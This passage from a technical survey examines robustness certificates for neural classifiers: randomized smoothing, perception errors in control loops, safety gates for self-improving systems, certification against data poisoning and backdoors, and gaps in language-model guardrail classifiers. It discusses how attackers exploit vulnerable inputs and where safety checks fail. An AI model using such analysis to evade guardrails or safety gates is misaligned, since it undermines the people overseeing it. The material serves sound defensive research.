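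Finally, the risk is an average over images and over single runs of the attack. An attacker who can choose the image may look for the vulnerable ones, which can make up almost a tenth of all images even if the classifier is safe by the definition. SquareAttack depends on random choices, so Liu and colleagues average its results over ten runs, which fits their definition, but a real attacker could run it ten times and keep any success. The bound also does not cover errors that accumulate over time when a classifier guides a machine.

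### Guarantees of other kinds

Two other statistical methods, randomized smoothing and probably approximately global robustness, also apply to large classifiers, but what they guarantee is different.

| | PROSAC | Randomized smoothing | Probably approximately global robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified classifier | The original | A noisy version of it | The original |
| Inputs covered | A random image, on average | One given image | Most inputs on which the classifier is confident |
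| Changes covered | Those that one attack finds within a budget | All within a certain ℓ₂ distance | All within a certain distance, if a formal method does the checking |
| Work required | One attack per calibration image and setting | Thousands of noisy copies per image | One distance check for each of many thousands of inputs |

*Randomized smoothing* changes the classifier before certifying it. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to each, and returns the class that the original classifier gives most often. Changing the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new distributions overlap, so the share of copies that receive a given label cannot change abruptly.

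If the most frequent class has a probability of at least p₁ and every other class has at most p₂, the answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ₂ norm below

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. In the worst case, a change of that size lowers the probability of the leading class from 90 to 50 percent, so another class can become equally likely.

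The result holds against every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented. However, the radius depends on estimates of p₁ and p₂, so it has a small chance of being too large. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the typical rate of false certificates below 0.1 percent and considers even this too high for security-critical uses. It also criticises the need for thousands to tens of thousands of classifications per image. The certified radius grows slowly with the number of noisy copies. If all copies receive the same label and the analyst wants 99.9 percent confidence, a thousand copies certify a radius of 2.5σ and 100,000 copies certify 3.8σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) nevertheless calls the method the state of the art in certifying robustness, because it works with large networks of any architecture.

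The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original one without the noise. The smoothed version can also be much less accurate, because ordinary classifiers perform poorly on noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to train the classifier on noisy images.

Liu and colleagues point out that smoothing certifies individual test images, while PROSAC's guarantee covers the whole population of images. PROSAC's counting argument works just as well for smoothing. An analyst can smooth the classifier, draw 1,000 random images and count those that it mislabels or cannot certify at a chosen radius. If the count is at most 80, then with 95 percent confidence the smoothed classifier is wrong or uncertified on at most 10 percent of all images. Apart from the small share of false certificates, this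 bound covers every ℓ₂ attack within the radius. A classifier that is always wrong would fail this test.

Without labels, a certificate does not show that an answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Smoothing certifies it everywhere, because no change to the input can alter its answer. They also note that an attacked image can receive a certificate. If the attack has pushed the image deep into the wrong class, the radius measures how far the image is from leaving that class.

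### Probably approximately global robustness

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) study how a classifier's robustness depends on its *score*, the number between 0 and 1 that it attaches to its answer. They draw many random inputs and record each one's score and its distance to the nearest input that receives a different label. For any score κ, the smallest distance among sampled inputs that score at least κ serves as a lower limit ρ on the distance for new inputs that also score at least κ.

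The sample has to be large enough to form an *ε-net*. For each pair of values κ and ρ, the inputs with a score of at least κ and a distance below ρ form a group. An ε-net contains at least one member of every such group that has a probability of ε or more. If the sample contains no member of a group, the group's probability is therefore below ε. Dividing ε by a lower limit on the probability of a score of at least κ gives an upper limit on the share of confident inputs that are fragile.

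The method needs 989,534 inputs for ε = 0.0001, scores that occur at least 1 percent of the time and 99 percent confidence. It then guarantees that fewer than 1 percent of the inputs with a score of at least κ have a distance below ρ. About 46,000 inputs without a counterexample would be enough for a single pair of κ and ρ fixed in advance, but the method needs more because it chooses κ and ρ from the data. The sample size does not depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network.

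The scope of the guarantee depends on how the analyst measures the distances. For two networks that recognise handwritten digits, Blohm and colleagues use a formal method based on bound propagation, which proves that no change within the recorded distance alters the label. With a looser target of 5 percent, the method needed 31,635 inputs, which took eight minutes for a network with 39,000 parameters and four hours for one with 1.7 million. For larger networks, they use a gradient-based attack, which may miss a closer input with a different label. The guarantee then covers only what this attack can find, as in PROSAC.

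Blohm and colleagues checked the limits on separate test images in 230 trials with 40 networks. The share of violations stayed within the guarantee in 211 trials and exceeded it in 19, which is more than one would expect at 99 percent confidence. They attribute most of the 19 to the sampling. They had no source of a million fresh images, so they produced the inputs by adding noise to existing ones. The theorem assumes independent draws from the distribution of inputs that the classifier will receive in use, and noisy copies of a few thousand images only approximate such draws.

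## Why neural classifiers do not fit the barrier conditions

Unlike PROSAC and randomized smoothing, a barrier certificate bounds the risk over a long series of steps, but its conditions refer to a state, a transition and an unsafe set. A network that labels photographs or messages has none of these, whereas a network that steers a car can use the car's.

### What is missing for a classifier

The drift condition takes an expectation over the next state, but a classifier only maps an input to a label. The next input does not depend on the current input or its label, so there is no transition over which to take that expectation.

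An analyst could treat the stream of photographs as the random process. Suppose each photograph is drawn independently, the classifier mislabels it with probability q, and the mislabelled photographs form the unsafe set. The expected next value of B is then always the same, because the present photograph has no influence on the next. The best certificate is 0 on the correctly labelled photographs and 1 on the others. It gives η = 0 and c = q, so the bound is qT, which is just the sum of the T error probabilities. A certificate improves on that sum only if the dynamics move the system away from the unsafe set, as the steering does in the lane example.

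The second condition requires B ≥ 1 at every unsafe state, so checking it requires a description of the unsafe set. For the lane, that description is |x| ≥ 2. No known formula over pixel values defines the photographs that contain a pedestrian, and none over characters defines harmful text, which is why people train classifiers for these tasks. Defining the unsafe set by the classifier's own labels would make the proof circular, because the dangerous inputs are the ones it mislabels as harmless. Human labels cover only finitely many examples, but the condition must hold for every unsafe input.

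*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) attributes the difficulty of analysing such systems to this lack of a specification, and adds that engineers also need specifications for ordinary work such as testing one module at a time. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that a monitor cannot compare the label with the true answer, because the true answer is not available while the system runs.

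Classifier inputs also have far too many variables for the methods that compute certificates. The systems in the earlier sections had at most ten variables. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels has 216,000, and a polynomial of degree two in that many variables has about 23 billion coefficients. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of this space, but nobody has a formula for that part. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) therefore replaces the camera with a generative model, a network that produces an image from a state and some random numbers. According to *VISION-SLS* (2026), control methods with guarantees are still mainly limited to low-dimensional settings or rely on separating state estimation from control.

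Text raises a different difficulty because a language model reads *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Tokens do not rule out a certificate in principle, since the barrier conditions allow a discrete state, as in the seven-state example of a k-inductive certificate. However, arguments that extend a condition from one point to its neighbours do not work directly on text, because there are no values between two tokens and changing a single token, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a message. Checking every message is also infeasible, because a list of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ messages of 100 tokens.

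The network's score usually changes continuously with the image, but the label also jumps at the *decision boundary*, for example where the score for "pedestrian" crosses 0.5. If a controller brakes for one label and not for the other, its output jumps there too. The barrier conditions permit such jumps, but the whole loop no longer has a Lipschitz constant. With bound propagation, a cell that the boundary may cross has to satisfy the drift condition for both labels, which can fail even if the classifier is right everywhere in the cell.

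### How a perception error enters the drift condition

A classifier inside a machine is part of a system with dynamics. It handles *perception*, which means turning sensor readings into an estimate of the state. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) splits such a system into three parts. The network outputs y = g(x) + v, where g(x) is the correct value, such as the position in the lane, and v is the perception error. The controller h turns this output into a command u = h(y), and the machine then moves to the state f(x, u). The image no longer appears in the model, so its 216,000 numbers do not matter, and the unsafe set is again a set of physical states. The difficult part is now the error v, whose behaviour the analyst has to learn from data.

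In the worked example, the next state is 0.9x + w, and the system must stay within 2 of zero for 20 steps. Suppose that a sensor measures the size of the offset and a camera with a classifier determines the side, left or right. If the label is right, the steering removes a tenth of the offset. If it is wrong, the car steers the wrong way and the offset grows by a tenth. With p(x) for the probability of a wrong label at x, the certificate B(x) = x²/4 satisfies

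E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] = B(x) + (0.40p(x) − 0.19)x²/4 + 0.0025.

As long as p(x) is at most 0.475 at every safe state, the middle term is never positive, so the smallest valid c is still 0.0025 and the bound on the probability of failure is still 0.1125. The certificate x⁴/16 is more sensitive, and an error rate of 10 percent at every state raises its bound from 0.0064 to 0.0074.

These calculations need the error rate at each state, not an average over states. Suppose the classifier is always wrong beyond |x| = 1.8, where training images were scarce, and rarely wrong elsewhere. Its average error rate may be low, but near the edge x²/4 now rises by up to 0.21 per step, so the 20-step bound exceeds 1. An analyst who knows where the errors occur can instead treat everything beyond 1.8 as unsafe and use the certificate x²/3.24, which gives a bound of 0.139.

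Measurement error often depends on the state. Geng and colleagues mention camera images that blur at high speed and laser sensors whose rays bounce off in certain positions. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) warns that a controller that ignores the error can violate its safety constraint even though a control barrier function guarantees safety for the true state. Measurement-robust control barrier functions allow for an error up to a fixed maximum size. Because that maximum has to cover the worst state, it makes the controller too cautious everywhere else.

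Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, study a car that brakes when a detector reports an obstacle. In their synthetic example, the probability of detection is 18 percent at 50 metres, 50 percent at 35 metres and 92 percent at 10 metres. The average between 5 and 50 metres is about 63 percent, far too optimistic for a car at 50 metres. They split the distance into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. They divide the permitted error probability by the number of bins so that all the intervals hold at once with the required confidence.

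They then widen each interval because the detection probability changes within a bin. Without this widening, the computed range for the car's safety contained the true value only when the bins were very small. The amount of widening comes from a curve fitted to the data, so the guarantee also assumes that the curve does not understate how fast the detection probability changes.

Another approach is to find how much perception error the control loop can tolerate. A *perception contract*, as Miao and colleagues describe it, assigns a set of permitted outputs to each state. The analyst proves that the controller keeps the system safe for every permitted output, and then has to show that the network's output always lies in the permitted set. The first step is ordinary verification, with the permitted sets replacing the missing definition of correct perception. The second depends on lighting,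 weather and the internals of a large network, so in practice engineers only test it on data.

Miao and colleagues used the contract in reverse while the car was driving, inferring the car's possible states from the network's output. The controller then acted on the most dangerous of these states. This correction prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 simulated driving scenarios where perception errors had led to one. The other 12 failures came from errors that the contract, learned from data, did not cover.

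### Errors that persist

The proof of the bound η + cT uses the expected next value of B given the entire past. The drift condition provides only the expectation given the present state. The two agree if each step's noise is independent of earlier noise, but perception errors often persist from one frame to the next.

Suppose that one run in ten is in fog, and that the classifier is wrong at every step in fog and never wrong in clear weather. An analyst who tests it on independent photographs measures an error rate of 10 percent at every offset and obtains the bound 0.0074 from x⁴/16. But in fog every step multiplies the offset by 1.1, and a car that starts at 0.5 has a probability of about 0.83 of being beyond 2 at step 20. The overall probability of failure from 0.5 is therefore at least 0.08, more than ten times the analyst's bound.

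The theorem is still correct, but the analyst applied it to an incomplete state. If the state includes the weather, the drift condition must also hold in fog, where x⁴/16 rises by 0.46 in a single step near the edge. The analyst then sees that this system has no useful certificate of that form.

### Taxiing by camera

Boeing has developed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway by straying more than 8 metres from the line, or to turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

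They divided the position into five ranges and the heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, and counted how often it reported each range for each true one, without analysing the network's 24 layers. This table of counts is a *confusion matrix*. Combined with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion, it gives a *Markov chain*, a random process on a finite list of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) had already used classification errors to analyse system failures in this way, partly because some misclassifications are much more dangerous than others.

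This model has only 15 combinations of position and heading, so a program can calculate the probability of failure exactly, which makes a certificate unnecessary. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps. The size of the network does not affect the computing time.

The position estimates show how strongly the errors depend on the state:

| True position | Images | Correct | Reported as centre |
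|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | 84% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

TaxiNet is least reliable where the aircraft is closest to leaving the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute its better performance at the centre to the training images, which mostly show an aircraft following the centre line. The network sometimes mistakes left for right, although they write that it never does. Their table contains eight images with this mistake in position, and for heading the network classified 11 percent of the images in which the aircraft pointed right as "left".

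The published rates and control rules are simple enough to work through a few steps by hand. An aircraft exactly on the line and pointing straight ahead receives the right command, to continue straight, only 61 percent of the time. The probability that it has turned too far after two steps is about 1 percent. These results come from a coarse model of an experimental system, but they show how the error table leads to a probability of failure.

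Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that errors in position and heading are independent. Their guard depends especially on the first assumption. It checks for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors, and if an image fails the check, the system takes another. The guard raised the accuracy for heading from 70 to 76 percent, and about 18 percent of the images failed it. If each new image fails independently, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.6 percent. If the cause is glare on the lens, the next two images will probably fail too, and the probability could be close to 18 percent.

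The error rates are also estimates from limited data. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but the computation finished within their two-hour limit only for horizons of up to four steps.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, studied the same network again and split the images by lighting. TaxiNet classified heading correctly on 91 percent of bright images and 54 percent of dark ones. They built a separate error table for each lighting condition and calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far within 40 steps. In the table below, the aircraft has at least a 90 percent probability of starting on the line and pointing straight.

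| Light in the first and last 20 steps | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn anew at each step | 0.307 |

The last row uses a single error table for all images, as the 2023 study did. Its result is close to the average of the all-bright and all-dark results, so it may describe a mix of bright and dark flights quite well. But it overstates the risk in steady bright light by a factor of ten and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. An airport deciding whether aircraft may taxi at night needs the figure for darkness.

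Splitting by lighting accounts only for the persistent condition that the analyst thought of. Within each condition, Watson and colleagues still assume errors are independent given the state, but two images taken a moment apart show the same cracks and paint marks, so an error on the first makes one on the second more likely. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a simulated version of the taxiing task, again with 15 states. It adds statistical bounds on the network's output and a shield, which restricts what the controller may do when perception is uncertain.

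In the fog example, wrongly assuming independence makes the machine look more than ten times safer than it is. The same mistake can also make a machine too cautious. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) describes a method that keeps a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. In a controlled test with correlated errors, assuming independence made this set up to 4.6 times larger than necessary, although the set still covered the true state as often as intended.

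### How small risks add up

If a classifier fails on 10 percent of its decisions, independently each time, the probability that it makes 100 decisions without a failure is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. PROSAC's limit α = 0.10 applies to one random image, so a certified classifier could fail on 10 percent of its decisions under constant attack.

Without independence, the error rate alone does not determine the probability of at least one failure. With an error rate of 10 percent per decision, that probability is only 10 percent over 100 decisions if the failures all fall in the same tenth of the runs, for example the runs in fog. If no two failures fall in the same run, it reaches 100 percent after ten decisions. By the *union bound*, which holds in every case, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

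To keep the total failure probability within 1 percent over 1,000 decisions, the union bound requires a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁵ per decision. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 300,000 independent tests without a failure, or about 474,000 if one test fails. Assuming that the decisions are independent would hardly help, because the total at 10⁻⁵ per decision would still be 0.995 percent.

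At 30 images a second, a classifier makes 1,000 decisions in 33 seconds. Keeping the same total risk over one hour of driving raises the number of tests needed to about 32 million. Less than three hours of video contains 300,000 images, but they aren't 300,000 independent tests, because most show nearly the same scene as the image before, and video from one sunny afternoon doesn't test the classifier in fog.

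The same arithmetic applies when Geng and colleagues bound perception errors from recorded runs. They use *conformal prediction*, which sorts the recorded errors and uses one of the largest as a limit for the next error. The simplest way to cover T steps is to split the total error probability α equally, so that each step gets α/T. For 1,000 steps and α = 5 percent, this requires at least 19,999 recorded runs. With that minimum number, the limit at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

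They therefore treat a whole run as one sample, so errors within a run may depend on each other in any way as long as the runs are independent. They also divide the state space into regions and compute a separate limit for each, so that large errors in one region don't enlarge the limits elsewhere. In tests with a simulated car on a hill and a small racing car, the regional limits gave much tighter predictions of where the car could go than limits that vary only with time.

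The dynamics of a system can greatly reduce the accuracy required of each decision. In the lane example, if the classifier has an independent 10 percent chance of error at each step, it has an 88 percent chance of making at least one error in 20 steps, but the car has at most a 0.74 percent chance of failing. A wrong label pushes the car outwards a little, and the following correct labels bring it back. A *guardrail classifier* labels the inputs or outputs of a language model as harmful or harmless. If a single harmful answer counts as a failure, later correct labels cannot make up for a wrong label that let one through.

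### Classifiers that guard a changing system

The same accumulation matters for a system that keeps modifying itself while a classifier decides which changes to allow. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) argues that no classifier can do this indefinitely. At step n, the system proposes a change to its parameters, and a *gate* accepts or rejects it. The gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ (the true positive rate).

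Scrivens wants the sum of all δₙ to be finite, which leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. The sum of all TPRₙ should be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting improvements. A gate that rejects every change would meet only the first requirement.

The gate bases its decision on features computed from the parameters. The central assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap: a set of feature values that has probability zero among unsafe changes also has probability zero among safe ones. Scrivens also limits, on average, how much more common a feature value can be among safe changes. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, then gives

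TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1.

If δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p > 1, and the limit on the feature values is strict enough, we can choose β so that pβ > 1. The sum of all TPRₙ is then finite, and the system eventually almost stops improving.

Suppose the gate bases its decision on a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and with mean 0 for unsafe changes and mean 1 for safe ones. The best threshold that accepts 10 percent of unsafe changes accepts 39 percent of safe ones. If the threshold accepts 1 percent of unsafe changes, it accepts 9 percent of safe ones, and if it accepts one in a million unsafe changes, it accepts only 0.009 percent of safe ones. Scrivens calculates that over a million steps, with the δₙ adding up to 1, the best classifier has a total TPR of about 87, compared with 500,000 for a gate that accepts half of all safe changes.

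The theorem does not cover every way of keeping the total risk finite. If δₙ = 1/(n·ln²n), the sum is finite, and Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier may still meet both requirements. In the bell-curve example it does, because TPRₙ eventually stays above 1/n, whose sum is infinite. Bounded risk and unbounded acceptance are therefore compatible even with overlap, although acceptances become very rare.

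Scrivens contrasts classifiers with what he calls a verifier. The verifier starts from parameters θ₀ that an expensive check has shown to be safe in a fixed list of scenarios, with the machine staying at least m from every obstacle. Let L be a Lipschitz constant that bounds how far the machine's path can shift per unit change in the parameters. All parameters within r = m/L of θ₀ are then safe in the same scenarios. The verifier accepts θ if its distance from θ₀ is less than r, so δₙ is zero and TPRₙ is positive.

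But this gate is also a rule that accepts or rejects, and Scrivens writes that the inequality constrains "any binary decision rule". Since the gate violates the inequality, one of the theorem's assumptions, the overlap, must fail for it. In the full parameter space, every θ is either safe or unsafe, so the set of all safe parameters has probability 1 among safe changes and 0 among unsafe ones. The changes themselves therefore cannot overlap, although Scrivens claims that they do. Overlap arises only when the features discard information, so that a safe θ and an unsafe one can have the same features.

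A classifier whose only feature is the distance from θ₀, with its threshold set at r, would make exactly the same decisions as the verifier. The contrast therefore depends on the information available to each gate. The verifier has access to all the parameters, a reference point known to be safe, and a valid L. A gate that receives only overlapping features faces the trade-off whether its rule comes from training or from a proof.

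*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports experiments with a simulated robot controller that has 240 parameters. Some classifiers used 13 summary features as input and others used all 240 parameters, and every one accepted many unsafe changes. One neural network classified all 1,000 training examples correctly but still failed on new ones. The theorem cannot explain the failures of the classifiers that used all 240 parameters, because the overlap assumption does not hold in that case. A more likely cause is that 1,000 examples are too few to learn the boundary in 240 dimensions.

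The two kinds of gate were also tested on different changes. The classifiers were tested on random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, about 19 percent of which were safe. The verifier was tested on changes 30 times smaller and accepted all 500 without an error. All 500 lay within the safe distance r, so a gate that accepts everything would have done equally well. At the size used for the classifiers, a typical change is about 21 times as long as r, and the verifier accepts fewer than one in a million.

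A system guarded by a single such test can accept infinitely many changes while staying within r of θ₀. To let it go further, Scrivens repeats the demanding check at a new reference point. In one typical run with a simulated robot arm among obstacles, the safety margin m shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten reference points. In one of five runs, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. The experiment used an estimate of L, and a valid L would have ruled these changes out.

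Scrivens also applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, again with an estimated L. The model counted as safe if it answered ten adversarial prompts acceptably. The gate accepted 158 of 200 training steps without a full check, and the final model answered all ten prompts acceptably. In a repeat with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 full checks failed, and the final model answered one prompt unacceptably. The margin m in these runs appears to be the share of prompts answered acceptably. This share jumps whenever one answer becomes unacceptable, so no finite L can convert it into a safe distance.

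## Ways to give a classifier a state and a specification

A neural classifier has no state, transition or unsafe set of its own, but researchers have found substitutes in the training process, the classifier's last layer and the conversation that a classifier guards.

| | Training on poisoned data | Last layer of a guardrail classifier | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The classifier's parameters | None | A summary of the conversation so far |
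| Transition | One training step | None | One query and its answer |
| Unsafe set | Final parameters with low test accuracy | Points in a "harmful" region that score as harmless | Turns with a harmful answer |
| Result | A bound on how often sampled conditions fail on new training runs | An exact answer for every point in the region | Safety, if the learned model is exact |
| Main assumption | Real attacks resemble the sampled ones | Harmful messages fall inside the region | The learned model and its safety labels are correct |

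### Training as a stochastic system

Training changes a network's parameters in many small steps. Each step draws a random batch of training examples and moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. The next parameters depend on the present ones and on the random draw, so training is a stochastic system. In *data poisoning*, an attacker alters some of the training examples to make the trained model fail, and the altered examples act as a disturbance to this system.

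The worked example already describes a tiny training process. Suppose a model has one parameter x, its estimate of an average, and each training example u follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the loss (x − u)²/2 and a step size of 0.1, one training step gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.1(x(t) − u(t)) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1u(t).

This is the system of the worked example, with w = 0.1u. The estimate starts within 0.5 of the true value, training lasts 20 steps, and an error of 2 or more is unsafe. Now let an attacker shift every example by up to δ, choosing each shift after seeing the current x. The worst shift pushes x away from zero, so for B(x) = x²/4 the expected next value is at most

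((0.9|x| + 0.1δ)² + 0.01)/4.

This exceeds B(x) by at most 0.0025 + 0.0132δ², and the probability of failure within 20 steps is at most 0.1125 + 0.263δ². If the user accepts a failure probability of 0.2, the attacker may shift the examples by up to 0.57. The largest perturbation that a certificate allows is its *certified radius*. The bound here holds against every attacker who stays within that radius, because the drift condition covers every shift at every state.

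*Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, 2026) extends this idea to image classifiers, using a time-varying certificate in which every cₜ is zero. Only B_T, the function for the final training step T, must be at least 1 at the unsafe parameters. The drift condition must hold for all parameters and all poisoning within the radius δ. The theorem also requires the functions to be nonnegative, although the conference slides do not list this condition. Under these conditions, the probability that training ends in the unsafe set is at most η, by Markov's inequality.

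Parameters are unsafe if the classifier's accuracy on a test set is below a chosen threshold. The unsafe set applies only at step T, because an untrained network guesses at random and would otherwise count as unsafe at the start. In an earlier version of the method, *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) used a single deterministic certificate, with B ≤ 0 at the initial parameters and B > 0 at the unsafe ones. They compared the poisoned network with a clean one after the same number of steps, so an untrained network counted as safe. But if poisoning stops a network from learning anything, its final parameters may also be possible initial parameters, and B would then have to be both positive and not positive at the same point.

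### Certified radii from sampled training runs

A ResNet of the size used in these experiments has about 11 million parameters, far too many for any of the exact methods. Both versions therefore represent the certificate as a neural network and test it with the scenario approach. The 2025 procedure has five steps:

1. Train the classifier thousands of times, each time with a new random start and poisoning of varying strength.
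2. Label each set of final parameters as safe or unsafe according to its test accuracy.
3. Train the network B until it satisfies the conditions on all these samples.
4. Train the classifier another N times and check the conditions on the new samples.
5. If a condition fails, reduce the radius and try again.

B is fixed before step 4, so the new samples test it independently. Solving (1−ε)ᴺ = β gives ε, which is 0.005 for N = 1,800 and β = 0.0001. If step 5 leads to several attempts, β should strictly be divided among them.

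The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The table gives some of the results, all with 99.99 percent confidence. The radius limits the change to each altered image, and the "sampled" radius is the largest at which the sampled classifiers kept the required accuracy.

| Data and classifier | Images altered | Required accuracy | Sampled radius | Certified radius | ε |
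|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small filter network | 100% | 90% | 0.14 (ℓ∞) | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| SVHN, fully connected network | 10% | 80% | 0.25 (ℓ∞) | 0.23 | 0.006 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 90% | 75% | 1.21 (ℓ₂) | 0.92 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 20% | 70% | 0.61 (ℓ₂) | 0.52 | 0.015 |

Taheri and colleagues also compared their method with RAB, a form of randomized smoothing that protects against *backdoors*, hidden patterns that later trigger a wrong answer. On MNIST, at a required accuracy of 80 percent, RAB certified a radius of 0.10 and the barrier method 0.15. On CIFAR-10, at 30 percent, the radii were 0.05 and 0.12. But the barrier method's larger radii come with a weaker guarantee, because it covers only most of the changes that its sampling produces, while smoothing aims to cover every change within its radius.

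The abstracts of both versions refer to worst-case poisoning, but in the 2025 proof ε is a share of poisoning scenarios drawn at random from a probability distribution. In each experiment, the scenarios came from a single attack method. The paper calls the certificate attack-agnostic because it doesn't require knowledge of how an attack works. Its guarantee still covers only scenarios drawn in the same way, so it doesn't extend to an attacker who invents a new method.

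The theorem also needs the certificate's step condition to hold during training, but the published algorithm stores only the first and last parameters of each run, so it never tests that condition in the middle of training. A user can avoid this problem by counting bad runs instead, as with the trajectories of Rickard and colleagues. If 1,800 new runs with poisoning inside the radius all end with sufficient accuracy, then with the same confidence, at most 0.5 percent of such runs end badly.

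Either way, the method takes a lot of computation, since every sample is a complete training run. The reported computing times range from 13 to 138 minutes, but they probably exclude most of the training. Otherwise, the first row of the table would mean 5,800 training runs in 53 minutes on a laptop, or about half a second per run.

Other researchers do bound the worst case, but without a barrier function. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* computes a set that contains all the parameters poisoned training could reach, much as bound propagation encloses a network's outputs. Taheri and colleagues object that such enclosures become loose as training goes on. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids this by solving the problem exactly, but only for small models.

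All these guarantees concern how robust training is to an attack. A certified classifier can still misclassify 10 percent of test images, and the certificate does not identify which ones.

### A harmful region in a guardrail's last layer

For a guardrail classifier, the missing piece is a definition of harmful text. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, look for one inside the network. The classifier turns a message of any length into a vector x with a fixed number of entries, 4,096 in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. Its last layer then computes the score

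σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and the classifier labels the message harmful if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Kezins and colleagues took 10,000 messages known to be toxic, drew a box around their vectors, and asked whether every point in the box scores above τ. This is not a barrier method, because nothing moves and there is no horizon. It does supply a specification that a computer can check.

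Suppose the box contains all x with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i. Since σ is increasing, the lowest score occurs where the sum inside it is lowest. Each term wᵢxᵢ depends on only one coordinate, so we can minimise the terms separately, taking xᵢ = lᵢ if wᵢ is positive and xᵢ = uᵢ if it is negative. The lowest possible sum is therefore

z_min = b + min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d).

If σ(z_min) exceeds τ, the classifier labels every point in the box harmful. Otherwise, the corner that gives z_min is a counterexample. The check is exact and takes one pass through the coordinates, whereas bounds propagated through all the layers of a large language model become too loose to use.

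Kezins and colleagues built three classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For all three, every configuration of boxes contained at least one point that the classifier scored as harmless, whether they used a single large box or several smaller ones around clusters of messages. This was also true when they lowered the threshold enough to catch all 100 harmful messages in a test set.

Such a point may not correspond to any message. For example, with two coordinates, w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the vectors of harmful messages might all lie on the line from (1, 0) to (3, 4), where every point has a score of 0.88. The smallest upright box around the line also contains the corner (1, 4), which has a score of 0.12, although no message lies near it. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the box to fit the main directions of the data, which in this example shrinks it to the line itself.

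Rotation is not enough when there are thousands of coordinates. Suppose that 4,096 rotated coordinates follow independent bell curves and contribute equally to the sum. Among 10,000 messages, the most extreme value of one coordinate is typically almost four standard deviations from the mean. The worst corner combines the extremes of all the coordinates, so its sum is about 250 standard deviations below the average message's sum. A classifier could therefore be excellent on real messages and still fail at that corner.

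All three classifiers miss some of the 10,000 harmful messages. The lowest scores were 0.070 with BERT, 0.002 with GPT-2 and 0.003 with Llama, while the standard thresholds were 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. A single box around all the messages contains these misses, so it had to fail the test. Scoring the messages one by one finds the same weakness and also shows which messages cause it, whereas nobody can translate a corner of the box back into text.

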